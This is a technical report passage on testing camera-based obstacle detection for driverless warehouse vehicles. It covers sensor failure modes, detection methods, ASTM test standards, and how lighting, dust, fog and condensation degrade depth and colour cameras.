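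Depth cameras have particular trouble with transparent, very dark and shiny surfaces. Bostelman and Shackleford (2009), in *Performance Measurements Towards Improved Manufacturing Vehicle Safety*, placed a range of objects in front of a time-of-flight camera. The camera detected the frame around a sheet of glass but never the glass itself, because its light passed through. Two cylinders side by side were hard to detect at 2 m, especially the flat black one, and disappeared beyond that. They blended into the floor and stood out only against a wall or another object. The camera also had trouble with a flat plate covered in reflective foil. The reflectors that some vehicles use to find their position distorted nearby distance measurements so much that upright surfaces seemed to lean backwards. Software could mask the affected region but not restore the correct distances. Today's cameras are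 better than this one, which had 176 × 144 pixels, but light still passes through glass, and matt black surfaces still reflect little of it.

An ordinary camera depends on contrast, so it picks up hardly any outline from a grey cardboard sheet on grey concrete. Brorsson reported this problem with the ceiling cameras at Volvo.

Holes are difficult to detect because most of a hole is out of sight. A camera at height H, looking across a gap of width w from a distance L, sees the far wall only to a depth of H·w/L. At a height of 0.5 m and a distance of 2 m, the camera sees only the top 2.5 cm of the far wall of a 10 cm gap between the dock and a lorry, however deep the gap is. A dock edge has no far wall, and if the yard lies 1.2 m below, the first ground visible to the same camera is 2 × 1.2/0.5 = 4.8 m beyond the edge. The depth image shows no floor in between.

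A kneeling person is large enough to detect and usually has enough contrast, but the outline can be hard to recognise if most people in the training images were standing. When someone is half hidden behind a pallet, some of the body parts the network responds to are out of view. A detector can also miss a new floor-scrubbing machine, even if it is large, matt and bright yellow, because the training data did not include that type of object (semantic shift).

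### Recognising objects or measuring free floor

A vehicle can search the image for objects on a list, or it can measure whether the floor ahead is free.

In the class-based method, a detector draws boxes around objects that belong to its list of classes, and the software treats the bottom edge of each box as the point where the object touches the floor. A stepladder may get no box because it isn't on the list, and a raised load may be put in the wrong place on the map because its bottom edge is above the floor.

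The geometric method uses a depth camera and needs no classes:

1. The camera measures a distance Z for every pixel it can. Software converts each pixel into a point in space, with the sideways position X = (u − c)·Z/f and a height calculated in the same way.
2. The software works out where the floor is, from the camera's mounting or by fitting a plane to the points, and gives each point a height above it.
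3. It discards points that are closer to the floor than a noise threshold.
4. It sorts the rest into the cells of a floor grid. A cell with several raised points is occupied, a cell with only floor points is free, and a cell with no measurements is unknown.

The stepladder now counts as an obstacle the first time the camera measures it. But the method has its own weaknesses in steps 3 and 4.

The noise threshold is necessary because an error in distance becomes an error in height. If a camera at height H measures a floor point at distance Z with an error δ, the point appears about δ·H/Z too high or too low. In the stereo example, a one-pixel matching error caused a distance error of 16 cm at 3 m and 67 cm at 6 m. For a camera 0.5 m up, that makes the floor appear 2.6 cm too high at 3 m and 5.6 cm too high at 6 m. A threshold of three times this error discards everything lower than 8 cm at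 3 m and 17 cm at 6 m. It removes a fork tip resting on the floor at both distances, and an empty pallet 12 cm high is detected only within about 4.4 m of the vehicle.

Bostelman and Shackleford had the same problem with real forks. They pushed the camera on a cart towards two steel tines, 25 cm or 50 cm above the floor, and judged from the recordings whether enough points clustered on the tines to count as a detection. The floor produced so much noise that they discarded all data below about 25 cm. In two of the runs with the tines at that height, the detection rate was 0%. Lowering the cut-off did not help, because the tines were then indistinguishable from the noise, and a steel cable cover in the floor registered as an obstacle.

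They then painted the edges of the tines with fluorescent paint and laid white poster board underneath. In three runs, they detected the tines for 93%, 100% and 67% of the approach, with the lowest figure in the fastest run. They admit that the scoring was subjective, so the improvement is better established than the exact percentages. Laying white board under every parked forklift is impractical, but painting the edges of the tines is cheap. The experiment also shows why testers have to try an obstacle on the building's own floor, since the floor alone can determine whether the obstacle is detected.

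The other weakness is unknown cells, which have no measurements and can result from glass, black packaging or the drop beyond a dock. If the planner treats unknown cells as free, the vehicle may drive into them. If it treats them as occupied, the vehicle stops at the dock edge but also stops unnecessarily at dark or shiny patches of floor. Buyers need to know which rule the supplier uses.

Software can also search the measured surface for drops. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* does this with a grid of ground heights z, comparing each cell with its four neighbours:

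κ = (sum of the four neighbouring heights − 4z)/Δ²

Here Δ is the cell width, which is 0.4 m in *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation*. A hole of depth d is likely to give a κ of at most 3d/Δ², and the software flags a cell if its κ is more than half of that. A long straight edge gives only d/Δ², because the cell just past the edge has three neighbours at its own level and one that is higher by d. A threshold chosen for holes 10 cm deep therefore detects a straight edge only if the drop is more than 15 cm. The drop at a loading dock is much larger than that, so the software would detect it if the sensor measures any ground below the edge. The method was developed for lidar and tried in simulation, so a warehouse would have to test it again with its own cameras.

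Li and Shao describe a simpler geometric check for the floor right in front of the vehicle, where lidar and ultrasonic sensors often fail to detect small objects. A laser projects a stripe across the floor and a camera records it. An object interrupts the stripe or displaces it in the image, and the displacement gives the object's height. Because the check detects objects only when they are close, it prevents a collision only if the vehicle is moving slowly.

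### What the two methods cover together

A vehicle can run both methods and stop if either detects something. The table lists what to expect based on how each method works, but trials still have to confirm this for a particular product.

| Obstacle | Detector with named classes | Depth camera and free-floor check | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, machine new to the site | may have no suitable class | detects it | covered |
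| Person kneeling or half hidden | score may be too low | detects any visible part above the threshold | covered as an obstacle, perhaps not as a person |
| Raised forks, overhanging load | may put it in the wrong place | detects it if the camera's view reaches high enough | covered within that view |
| Object coloured like the floor | little contrast | detects it if it is tall enough | covered above the noise threshold |
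| Strap, loose board, fork tip on the floor | few pixels, often no class | below the noise threshold | mostly not covered |
| Clear film, glass | little contrast, often no class | may measure only what is behind it | mostly not covered |
| Matt black object | may have no class or little contrast | may get no measurement | depends on the rule for unknown cells |
| Hole, dock edge | usually no class | floor is missing from the image | depends on the rule for unknown cells |

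Recognising that an obstacle is a person is still useful after the geometric check has detected it, because the planner can then slow down earlier and leave more room.

The combination helps more when the two methods miss different objects. Suppose that each misses 10 out of 100 test obstacles. The combination misses ten if both methods miss the same ten straps and sheets of film, but none if they have no misses in common. The separate miss rates are 10% in both cases, so a test report has to list the obstacles that both methods missed. Combining the methods can also increase false stops. If each causes three a day, the vehicle may make up to six.

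### Detectors that take a description in words

Some newer detectors have an "open vocabulary" instead of a fixed list of classes. They use a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, so that a user can describe in words what to look for. A vehicle with such a detector could in principle detect a stepladder once a user typed "stepladder".

Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial ReMEmbR*, tested two NVIDIA models of this type on warehouse images. Their system stores what a whole fleet's cameras capture in a compact form that an operator can search, and uses it to keep a live map of traffic in the aisles. The test used 914 consecutive frames from a single simulated drive. According to the simulator's records, the zone ahead contained another vehicle or agent in 607 frames and was clear in 307.

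They compared three ways of answering the question "is there traffic ahead?":

- **Embedding.** One model, Cosmos-Embed1, converts the image into a list of 768 numbers, v. It does the same with short phrases such as "a warehouse aisle blocked by a forklift" and "an empty warehouse aisle". The software averages six phrases for an occupied aisle and three for a clear one, which gives two reference lists, p_occ and p_clr. It reports traffic if v·p_occ is greater than v·p_clr, in other words if the image is closer to the "occupied" phrases.
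- **Detection.** The other model, Cosmos3-Edge, receives an instruction in words and returns a labelled box for each vehicle or agent in the path.
- **Description.** Cosmos3-Edge writes a sentence about the scene, and a language model reads the sentence and answers yes or no.

| Method | Frames with a usable result | Traffic frames recognised | Clear frames recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
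| Embedding | 914 | 73.8% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Detection | 844 | 88.4% | 42.3% | 65.3% |
| Description | 902 | 27.1% | 91.1% | 59.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recognition rates, so a system that always answered "traffic" would score 50%. None of the three methods is close to reliable enough for obstacle detection. The method with the highest balanced accuracy missed traffic in 159 of the 607 frames. Detection missed traffic less often, but it reported traffic in more than half of the clear frames and gave no usable answer for 70 frames after up to three attempts at each.

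We can also learn little from the trial about unfamiliar obstacles, because its question excluded most of them. The detection method was instructed to look only for whole vehicles or agents in the path, to ignore fixtures and not to use the label "obstacle". The correct answers also counted only agents, so the correct answer for an aisle blocked by a stray pallet would have been "clear", even though one of the phrases for an occupied aisle mentions a pallet.

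Small objects are also difficult for the embedding method because it condenses the whole frame into a single list of numbers, which dilutes the details, as Yammine and colleagues acknowledge. A strap 2 pixels high would barely change that list. The method is also slow. On the vehicle's computer, Cosmos-Embed1 took 11.76 s to process a six-frame clip, and a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 17.6 m in that time. This delay is acceptable for a traffic map, and the system leaves obstacle avoidance to each vehicle's own navigation.

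Anyone considering an open-vocabulary detector for obstacles can test it on photographs from their own building. They should run each photograph once with a prompt that names the object and once with a general prompt, such as "anything on the floor that a vehicle could hit". The result from the general prompt matters more, because the prompts used in operation won't name objects that nobody expected.

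### What warehouse image collections leave out

Existing sets of warehouse images mostly serve to train software that handles loads, which limits their use for testing obstacle detectors. LOCO (Logistics Objects in Context), which researchers at the Technical University of Munich published in 2020, labels five kinds of object: pallets, small load carriers, stillages, forklifts and pallet trucks. It has no labels for people, ladders, straps, loose boards, stretch film or holes. The collection that Sutar and colleagues used for their forklift labels only pallets and pallet openings.

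Unlabelled objects may still appear in the pictures, and they can teach the network to miss obstacles. If a ladder in the background of a training image has no label, the training program penalises the network for drawing a box around it, and the network learns to ignore ladders. A high score on such a collection is useful evidence about pallets, but to assess obstacle detection, a tester has to count the labelled examples of each obstacle type. Most of the types in the first table will have none, so the tester has to build a separate set.

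### Describing an obstacle so that others can rebuild it

If a report says only that the vehicle detected "a wrapped pallet", nobody can repeat the test after a software update or compare two suppliers. The American standards organisation ASTM offers a common format for descriptions in its practice F3381, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Describing Stationary Obstacles Utilized within A-UGV Test Methods* (2019). (A-UGV is ASTM's abbreviation for driverless ground vehicles of every degree of autonomy.)

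The tester first states whether the obstacle is *genuine*, meaning an existing object with a make and model, or an *artifact* that somebody built for the test. Artifacts are easier to reproduce. The tester then names each part of the obstacle and records:

- its shape: bar, panel, cuboid, sphere, cone or "other", which covers things like a pile of fabric
- whether each face is closed or open
- whether it tapers, and whether its edges are square, chamfered or rounded
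- its width, depth and height, and its elevation, which is the distance from the floor to its lower edge
- its material, and the colour, reflectivity, opacity, porosity and uniformity of its surface.

F3381 describes an object's actual properties, regardless of what a sensor measures. For example, a lidar may hardly detect the flat black side of a wooden box, but the description still gives the box's true size because another vehicle's sensors may detect it easily.

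One could fully describe a wrapped pallet with an overhanging board by specifying that the pallet has standard American dimensions, that one deck board has slid forwards by 40 cm, and that the front of the obstacle is the side where the board sticks out.

| Part | Shape, faces and edges | Width × depth × height | Elevation | Material and surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pallet | horizontal panel; open at the fork entries; square edges | 122 × 102 × 12 cm | 0 cm | wood, uncoated, pale brown, matt, opaque; gaps between boards |
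| B: protruding part of the board | horizontal bar; all faces closed; square edges | 9 × 40 × 1.6 cm | 10.4 cm | same wood as A, solid |
| C: cartons | cuboid; all faces closed; square edges | 115 × 95 × 110 cm | 12 cm | cardboard, brown, matt, opaque, uniform |
| D: wrap around the cartons | "other": open at top and bottom; rounded edges | 116 × 96 × 110 cm | 12 cm | polyethylene film, clear, glossy, flexible |
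| E: loose end of the wrap | "other": strip hanging from the front left corner | 10 × 0 × 12 cm | 0 cm | same film as D, moves in a draught |

The tester adds the accuracy of the measurements (here ±0.5 cm, or ±0.1 cm for the board), photographs from several angles and a drawing if one exists. If the board breaks during the trials, the obstacle counts as a new one and needs a new description. Only flexible parts, such as the strip of film, may change shape.

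The board is between 10.4 and 12 cm above the floor, so a laser scanner's beam at 10 cm passes under it and measures the pallet behind. A vehicle that stops 30 cm short of the pallet then hits the board. The stereo camera in the earlier example would discard the board at 6 m and might just detect it at 3 m. A class-based detector may recognise the pallet but draw a box that leaves out the board. The tester can find out where detection fails by rebuilding the obstacle with the board protruding by 20 cm and then 10 cm, and keeping everything else the same.

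F3381 covers only stationary objects on or above the floor, so it excludes holes. It also excludes walls and racks that are known in advance. For a hole, the tester can use the same headings to record the width, length, depth, edges and whatever is visible at the bottom. Under F3381, the tester records the colour of the obstacle but not of the surrounding floor. The floor colour and the lighting belong in a separate record of the test conditions.

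Testers can start with ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (F3588, 2022), which lists everyday objects with exact dimensions. ASTM surveyed manufacturers, users and researchers about which objects their vehicles most need to detect and avoid. The set includes the pallet above, a rack, a wire cart, a step ladder 183 cm high, black steel forks 5 cm thick and a black cable cover 11.4 mm high. It also includes the three test pieces from B56.5, which are the two flat black cylinders used to test detection of people and a polished metal plate half a metre square.

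The set contains no stretch film, loose boards, kneeling people or holes. It includes a cable cover but leaves out loose cables, because leaving cables across a path is unsafe. This is reasonable for a repeatable standard, but a vehicle may still encounter loose cables in a warehouse.

Another drawback of a public list is that a supplier can buy exactly these objects and train on them. The ladder in the set then no longer tests how the vehicle responds to an unfamiliar object. The buyer should therefore keep some obstacles secret until the day of the test, including at least one for each row of the table comparing the two methods. The supplier can add them to the training data afterwards, but the next test needs new ones.

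### Trials with a moving vehicle

In *Preliminary Development of a Test Method for Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Norton and Yanco (2016) noted that there was no standard way to compare how well vehicles detect and avoid obstacles. They began classifying the relevant physical characteristics of obstacles, built props to represent them, and ran a small mobile robot against the props to validate the method. They planned to take the work to the ASTM subcommittee that later published F3381, which also breaks obstacles down into physical characteristics. Norton, Gavriel and Yanco (2019) continued this work in *A Standard Test Method for Evaluating Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Capabilities*.

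The most instructive trial with small obstacles used toy blocks. Yoon, Bostelman and Virts (2022), in *Grid-Video Measurement Method for A-UGV's Small Obstacle Avoidance Performance*, started from two objects common on factory floors: unfolded cardboard boxes, to which vehicles respond in varying ways, and hinged door chocks, which vehicles typically fail to recognise. They marked a grid on the floor around a block 130 mm high and 15 mm deep, filmed the vehicle as it approached, and used the video to measure the distance at which it detected the block. They tested two block widths (31.5 and 63 mm), two speeds and two brightness levels, running each combination 30 times for a total of 240 runs.

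Speed had a large effect on the average detection distance, and the width of the block had a small one. Brightness mainly affected how much the distance varied from run to run. The success rate varied greatly between combinations of these factors, and in the hardest one the vehicle did not detect the block in any of the 30 runs. Testing only an easier combination would not have revealed this failure.

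The spread of detection distances deserves as much attention as the average. Suppose a vehicle needs 1.58 m to stop and detects a block at 2.0 m on average. If the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the vehicle almost always detects the block in time. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 m, it detects the block too late in one run in five.

ASTM F3265, *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), covers a person or object that suddenly enters the path of a vehicle already too close to stop. In that case, B56.5 requires the vehicle to start braking, but not to avoid contact. A manufacturer can check the braking in the vehicle's internal logs, but the user may not be able to read them, so F3265 uses a video camera instead.

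The tester first places a cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high in the path and confirms that the vehicle stops before touching it in five runs at half the rated speed and five at full rated speed. Then the vehicle sets off again, and a technician uses a small cart to push the cylinder into its path, inside the zone where a detection triggers a stop. Two light beams switch on lamps in the camera's view when the cylinder and the vehicle cross them, marking the time of each crossing. The floor beside the path is marked with a 5 cm grid.

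The vehicle's speed follows from the grid and the frame rate. If its front covers 25 cm in five frames at 30 frames a second, it is moving at 1.5 m/s. If it covers only 15 cm in the last five frames before contact, its speed has fallen to 0.9 m/s. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the vehicle has shed

1 − (0.9/1.5)² = 0.64

or 64% of its energy, and slightly more by the moment of contact, since it is still braking. If the speed does not change at all, either the detection or the braking came too late.

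The cylinder mainly tests the safety scanner and the brakes. The tester can learn about the camera by repeating the runs with a black carton or a kneeling dummy and comparing the delay between the lamp and the first loss of speed. F3265 covers only the test pieces from B56.5, so these results belong under a separate heading. F3265 also does not measure whether the load stays upright.

Neither F3381 nor F3265 measures how a vehicle reacts to an ordinary object that has been standing in its path from the start. In December 2021, ASTM started drafting a test for this, *New Test Method for A-UGV Reaction to Detected Stationary Objects*. It would record whether the vehicle stops or drives around the object and how repeatably it does so. Ballots in 2022 and 2023 both ended with a decision to vote again. Until a final version appears, a buyer and supplier can agree on their own procedure and use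 the floor grid and video from F3265.

Trials involving people or drops need special precautions. When testing whether a moving vehicle stops for a kneeling person, a dummy should take the person's place. A network may respond differently to a dummy, so it is also worth taking pictures of real people with the vehicle parked and running them through the same software. For holes, NIST (2018) describes a test area it built that includes a ramp with gaps of adjustable width and length. A warehouse without one can park the vehicle at several distances from the dock edge, with a solid barrier between its wheels and the drop, and check whether the software's floor grid marks the cells beyond the edge as free, occupied or unknown. The barrier has to be low enough, or far enough to the side, that the camera does not detect it instead of the edge.

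## Testing under changing light and air

The detection distances from an obstacle trial hold only for the light and air of that trial. A vehicle that detects a black carton at 2 m under steady lamps may not detect it until 1 m when low sun behind the carton shines into the lens. Testers therefore have to find out where and when the light and air in the building are worst, and repeat the trials under those conditions.

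| Place or event | What changes | Likely effect on the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Dock door opens to the sun | bright patch on the floor, glare towards the lens, strong infrared | white areas in the image, errors in depth |
| Aisle with motion-switched lamps | dark to lit as somebody arrives | wrong exposure in the first images |
| Skylights | sharp-edged patches that move with the sun and vanish under cloud | false edges |
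| Night shift | no daylight, often fewer lamps | noise, motion blur |
| Failed or replaced lamp | a dark gap, or a new colour or flicker | missed objects, uneven brightness |
| Polished floor, stretch film | mirror images of lamps and windows | false obstacles, gaps in depth |
| Other vehicles | headlamps, flashing beacons, infrared from their sensors | unstable detections, errors in depth |
| Dust and fog | less contrast, bright specks | shorter detection distance, false obstacles |
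| Door between a cold and a warm zone | water condenses on the lens | the whole image blurs |

If a picker stands still long enough for motion-switched lamps to go out, the vehicle encounters that person in the dark.

### What light does to an ordinary image

Illuminance, measured in lux, is the amount of light that falls on a surface. If a vehicle drives from an aisle at 200 lux into a patch of sun at 20,000 lux, the light increases by a factor of 100, or log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 of the stops photographers use, each of which is a doubling.

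Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, give the dynamic range of an ordinary camera as about 60 decibels, so the brightest and darkest tones in one image can differ by a factor of about 1,000, or 10 stops. A warehouse scene can exceed this range. If a sunny patch receives 100 times as much light as the aisle, and a white carton reflects 80% of the light while black film reflects 4%, the carton in the sun is 100 × 20 = 2,000 times as bright as the film in the aisle, and no single exposure covers both. If the camera exposes for the aisle, the pixels in the sunny patch saturate, or reach their maximum value. A person in pale clothes and the floor behind them may then both come out pure white.

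If the camera sets its exposure for sunlit areas, the dark parts of the image become noisy. A pixel converts light into electrons, and the number of electrons varies randomly by about its square root. Reading the pixel adds more noise, 5 electrons in Feng and Zhou's camera model. A grey surface that yields 2,000 electrons in the sun has noise of √(2,000 + 5²) = 45, so the signal is 44 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the same surface yields 20 electrons with noise of √(20 + 5²) ≈ 6.7, so the signal is only three times the noise. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the signal and the noise together.

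Cameras correct their exposure automatically, but with a delay. Feng and Zhou simulated this delay with a time constant of 0.5 s. If the error in stops shrinks exponentially at that rate, an error of 6.6 stops takes 0.5 × ln(6.6) ≈ 0.94 s to fall to one stop. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time, almost all of the 1.58 m it needs to stop. Some cameras adjust faster, so the delay is worth measuring.

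A long exposure also smears anything that moves. For an object that crosses the view at speed v and distance Z, during an exposure of t, the smear is

f·v·t/Z = 600 × 1.5 × 0.010/2 = 4.5 pixels

with a focal length of 600 pixels, an exposure of 10 ms, a speed of 1.5 m/s and a distance of 2 m. A leg 12 cm wide is 36 pixels across at that distance and remains easy to make out. A pole 1.5 cm wide is only 4.5 pixels across, so the blur spreads it over 9 and weakens its edges. If the camera lengthens the exposure to 30 ms in a dim aisle, the smear grows to 13.5 pixels. Turning smears the whole image, however far away the objects are: at 30° per second, a 10 ms exposure smears it by about 3 pixels.

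Shorter exposures reduce blur, and good light makes them possible. *SenseShift6D* (2025), which presents a collection of test images with varied light and camera settings, found that exposures below 1 ms were comparable to automatic exposure in well-lit surroundings. At 1 ms, the smear in the example is less than half a pixel.

Short exposures make lamp flicker more visible. Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, or 100 times a second in Europe. A 10 ms exposure covers exactly one cycle, so every image receives the same amount of light. A 2 ms exposure may catch a bright or a dim part of the cycle, so successive images differ in brightness. If the camera reads its rows one after another, the flicker produces dark bands in the image. An exposure setting that has worked for years can therefore stop working when the warehouse installs lamps with different electronics.

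Flashing lights on other vehicles can also disturb a detector. In road tests, *PaniCar* (2025) measured four detectors' confidence in recognising a car with emergency lights. Confidence stayed high when the lights were off or the surroundings were bright enough, but became less stable when the lights flashed in the dark. Testers can look for the same effect by parking a forklift with its beacon on in an unlit aisle.

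### What light does to a depth camera

Some depth cameras project a pattern of infrared dots. Infrared in sunlight can drown out the dots, and shiny surfaces redirect or distort the pattern. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) describes how these problems affect the Intel RealSense D435, a common camera of this type. The depth image has holes and large false spikes, which the mapping software can turn into obstacles that do not exist.

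A stereo camera without a projector may match reflections in a polished floor between its two images. The reflection of a lamp 8 m above the floor appears 8 m below it. If the software matches that reflection, it calculates a point far beneath the floor, which could cause a free-floor check to falsely report a hole.

A time-of-flight camera that measures the lag of flickering light needs several readings for each distance. With four readings A₀ to A₃, each a quarter of a cycle apart, the lag φ and the distance Z follow from

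tan φ = (A₃ − A₁)/(A₀ − A₂) and Z = c·φ/(4π·F)

where c is the speed of light and F is the flicker rate. Steady background light adds the same amount to all four readings and cancels out in the subtractions. Its random variation does not cancel. If sunlight increases the total light in each reading a hundredfold, the noise grows tenfold, and with enough sunlight the pixel saturates and gives no distance at all.

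The camera takes the readings one after another, so motion can also cause errors. At the edge of a walking person, some readings come from the person and others from the wall behind, and the calculated distance may match neither. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot sensors, reproduces these errors and those caused by background light.

Three further disturbances affect these cameras:

- **Multiple reflections.** Near a corner, some of the light bounces off both the floor and the wall before it returns. This detour makes the measured distance too long.
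- **Scattering inside the camera.** Light from a bright object close to the lens spills onto pixels that face the background. *A Calibration Method for Indirect Time-of-Flight Cameras to Eliminate Internal Scattering Interference* (2025) corrects this with measurements at several object distances and exposure times, but only up to a certain strength. A load in shiny wrap on the vehicle's own forks could cause it.
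- **Other emitters.** A second vehicle's time-of-flight camera may flicker at the same rate and add light that the first camera cannot separate from its own.

How much all this matters depends on the lamp. *Event Spectroscopy* (2025) compared depth cameras in low light and then under bright external lighting.

| Camera | Error in low light | Error in bright light | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSense D435 with projected dots | 0.965 cm | 1.728 cm | +79% |
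| RealSense D435 as plain stereo | 1.000 cm | 2.253 cm | +125% |
| Kinect V2, time of flight | 1.075 cm | 1.142 cm | +6% |
| Pico Flexx 2, time of flight | 1.227 cm | 1.195 cm | −3% |

(The paper gives 44% and 56% for the first two rows because it divides by the error in bright light.) Plain stereo got worse in bright light, but *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) cites earlier work in which a stereo camera without a projector also performed worse in low light.

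The time-of-flight cameras seem almost unaffected by changes in light, and *Stabilizing Fast Dynamical Systems Using Time-of-Flight Cameras* (2026) reports a similar result. A controller used a time-of-flight camera to help balance a pendulum on a cart, in ten trials each at about 0, 500 and 2,000 lux. The average angle error stayed near a quarter of a degree at all three light levels.

However, *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) found that false detections rose sharply under a bright halogen lamp, which emits a lot of infrared, though moderate changes in light had done no harm. It concludes that its method is impractical for a robot that moves from indoors into sunlight. The pendulum trials are good evidence for night shifts, but because they did not include sunlight, they are poor evidence for vehicles working near an open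 dock door during the day.

Testing a depth camera by the dock door requires real sunlight. A lux meter weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which leaves out infrared, so a patch of sun and an LED lamp can give the same reading but affect the camera quite differently.

*Evaluation and Comparison of Different Time of Flight Cameras for Outdoor Applications* (Qiu, Martínez-Sánchez and Arias, 2023) lists sunlight among the main limits on using these cameras outdoors. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a time-of-flight camera worked well when pointed up at the underside of an orchard canopy, with few washed-out areas. When pointed sideways, it returned no depth for posts and trunks within its range. A successful trial in one viewing direction therefore does not show that the camera will work in another.

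### Fog, dust and condensation

Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. If visibility is 10 m, as it might be at a freezer door where cold air meets warm air, an object 3 m away keeps only about e^(−3.9 × 3/10) = 31% of its contrast. Fog droplets also reflect the light a depth camera emits, and the camera may register them as an obstacle right in front of the vehicle.

Airborne dust can do the same, and it also settles on the lens. A dusty lens may give a usable image in the shade but a milky one when the sun strikes it. Testers should therefore repeat the low-sun trials with the lens as dirty as it can get between scheduled cleanings.

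Condensation forms when the lens is colder than the dew point of the surrounding air. On a loading dock at 15 °C and 60% relative humidity, the dew point is about 7 °C. A vehicle that arrives from a freezer at −25 °C collects water on its lens until the glass has warmed above 7 °C. The time this takes depends on how long the vehicle was in the freezer, so a trial after a two-minute visit is of little use for predicting the time needed after an hour's work there. Testers can photograph a printed chart with the vehicle's camera every few seconds after the vehicle leaves the freezer and note when the image becomes sharp again.

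### How much detectors lose

For their main experiments, Feng and Zhou took six of the brighter sequences from a set of road recordings and darkened them in software by up to 7 stops, with realistic noise and a simulated camera that could amplify its signal up to 16 times. They scored the detector by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. With up to 3 stops of darkening, the detector kept 87% of its original AP. It kept 36% at 6 stops and 18% at 7.

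The sharp drop came after the camera had reached its amplification limit, so good results at 200 and 100 lux are weak evidence about performance at 5 lux. This limit differs between cameras. Results on real night recordings were somewhat better than in the simulation, probably because the real camera could adjust further and the scenes contained lamps.

In those night recordings, the detector found 38% of the people. It did worse on moving objects. Among medium-sized objects in low light, it found 43% of those that were nearly still in the image but 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels between images taken 33 ms apart. The crossing object in the blur example moves 15 pixels in that time. These percentages will not apply to a warehouse, where lamps are closer and vehicles slower, but the drop with motion is a good reason to include moving objects in every low-light test.

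There is also evidence that some detectors hardly react to night. Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, trained three types of detector to recognise open and closed doors from an indoor robot. At night, with only artificial light and some rooms completely dark, the general-purpose versions in one building scored 26, compared with 25 by day. (The score is AP averaged over open and closed doors.)

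Antonazzi and colleagues call these general-purpose detectors robust to changes in light, but their score had little room to fall, since they correctly identified only 29% of the doors by day. Versions given extra training on daytime images from the same building fell from 85% by day to 56% at night, so a buyer who had seen only the daytime score would have expected far too much of them at night. The extra training was still worthwhile, because these versions were more than twice as good at night as the general-purpose ones.

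Results from working factories are harder to find. In *Fault-Tolerant Control of AGVs via Deep Feature Enhancement and Multi-Source Verification*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a laser-guided AGV with an added depth camera in an electronics factory. The 220 m route included mirror-like surfaces, metal fences and abrupt lighting changes. Over 300 laps with each version of the software, the share of false stops fell from 23.7% to 2.1%.

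The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and there are other reasons to be careful with it. Zhou and colleagues started with only 76 images, which they expanded to 760 by altering them. They changed the detector, the rules for dismissing false obstacles and the braking response together, so we cannot tell which change helped. They also give no separate result for the areas with changing light. The numbers are hard to reconcile too. If the "continuous range" of 45.2 m is the distance between stops, the old software alone stopped about 1,460 times in 66 km, yet the paper counts 1,452 avoidance events for both versions combined.

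More seriously, the paper gives no rate of missed obstacles, and a system can reduce false stops by missing real obstacles. One of its rules discards a doubtful camera detection as a reflection if the laser scanner has no return from the same place. This removes many reflections, but it could also discard the detection of a raised fork above the scanner's beam.

### Planning the trials with ASTM F3218

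To compare results, testers need a common way to describe the conditions. ASTM F3218, *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019), provides one. It divides light into five levels, with the same lux limits as the 2017 edition, but sets no pass marks. The warehouse examples in the last column are not part of the standard.

| Level | Lux | ASTM's example | In a warehouse |
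|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | dark | aisle with its lamps off |
| 2 | 2 to 99 | dim | aisle with failed lamps |
| 3 | 100 to 1,000 | office | normally lit aisle |
| 4 | 1,001 to 9,999 | high-intensity work light, spotlight | floor below a skylight |
| 5 | 10,000 and above | full sunlight | sunny patch by a dock door |

The levels are broad, so the record should also include the actual reading. Level 5, for example, covers two results from Mech-Mind's *LSR L Anti-Ambient-Light Performance*, the manufacturer's own test of a fixed laser-projection camera. The limit for a cardboard box at the full projection size was about 16,000 lux of sunlight, but with adjusted settings the camera worked at 40,000 lux.

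F3218 also distinguishes direct light, which shines at the vehicle's sensors, from ambient (indirect) light, which reaches the scene without being aimed at them. Reflections from very shiny surfaces count as direct light. A dock door can therefore need separate trials when it is ahead of the vehicle and when it is behind, even at the same lux level. The tester also records each light source's position, height, main colour and peak wavelength, and any external emitters, such as other time-of-flight cameras or the warning lights on forklifts. For the air, the standard grades particle density as clear, moderate or dense, and also covers temperature, humidity and dew point.

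In the 2017 edition, ASTM described exposure to light as continuous or transitional. The 2019 edition uses three terms:

- **Static** conditions are similar throughout the test area.
- **Dynamic** conditions change during the test, as when a door opens. The tester records the change time.
- **Transitional** conditions differ between parts of the test area, as at the edge of a sunny patch. The tester records the transition distance.

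Transitions need their own trials because a camera can work well before and after one but fail during it. Feng and Zhou simulated a vehicle driving at 4.25 m/s from a lamp-lit tunnel into a sunny yard. At the worst moment, 35% of the pixels had saturated, and the detector found none of the three labelled vehicles. The camera's exposure recovered about 0.4 s later. Static trials in the tunnel and the yard would have missed this failure, as would an average over the whole 10-second run.

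For a warehouse, a test plan could look like this:

1. Measure the light along the route at different times, including a clear day with low sun. Hold the meter level at floor height, then at the height of the camera and facing the way it faces.
2. Run static trials at the darkest and brightest levels on the route and at the usual one.
3. Run transitional trials in both directions, from dark to bright and from bright to dark. Place the obstacle about one stopping distance beyond the boundary. If it is 10 m further on, the exposure will have settled before the obstacle matters.
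4. Run dynamic trials in which a door opens or the lamps switch on while the vehicle approaches.
5. Repeat the hardest cases with the light shining into the lens, at full speed and with a moving dummy.

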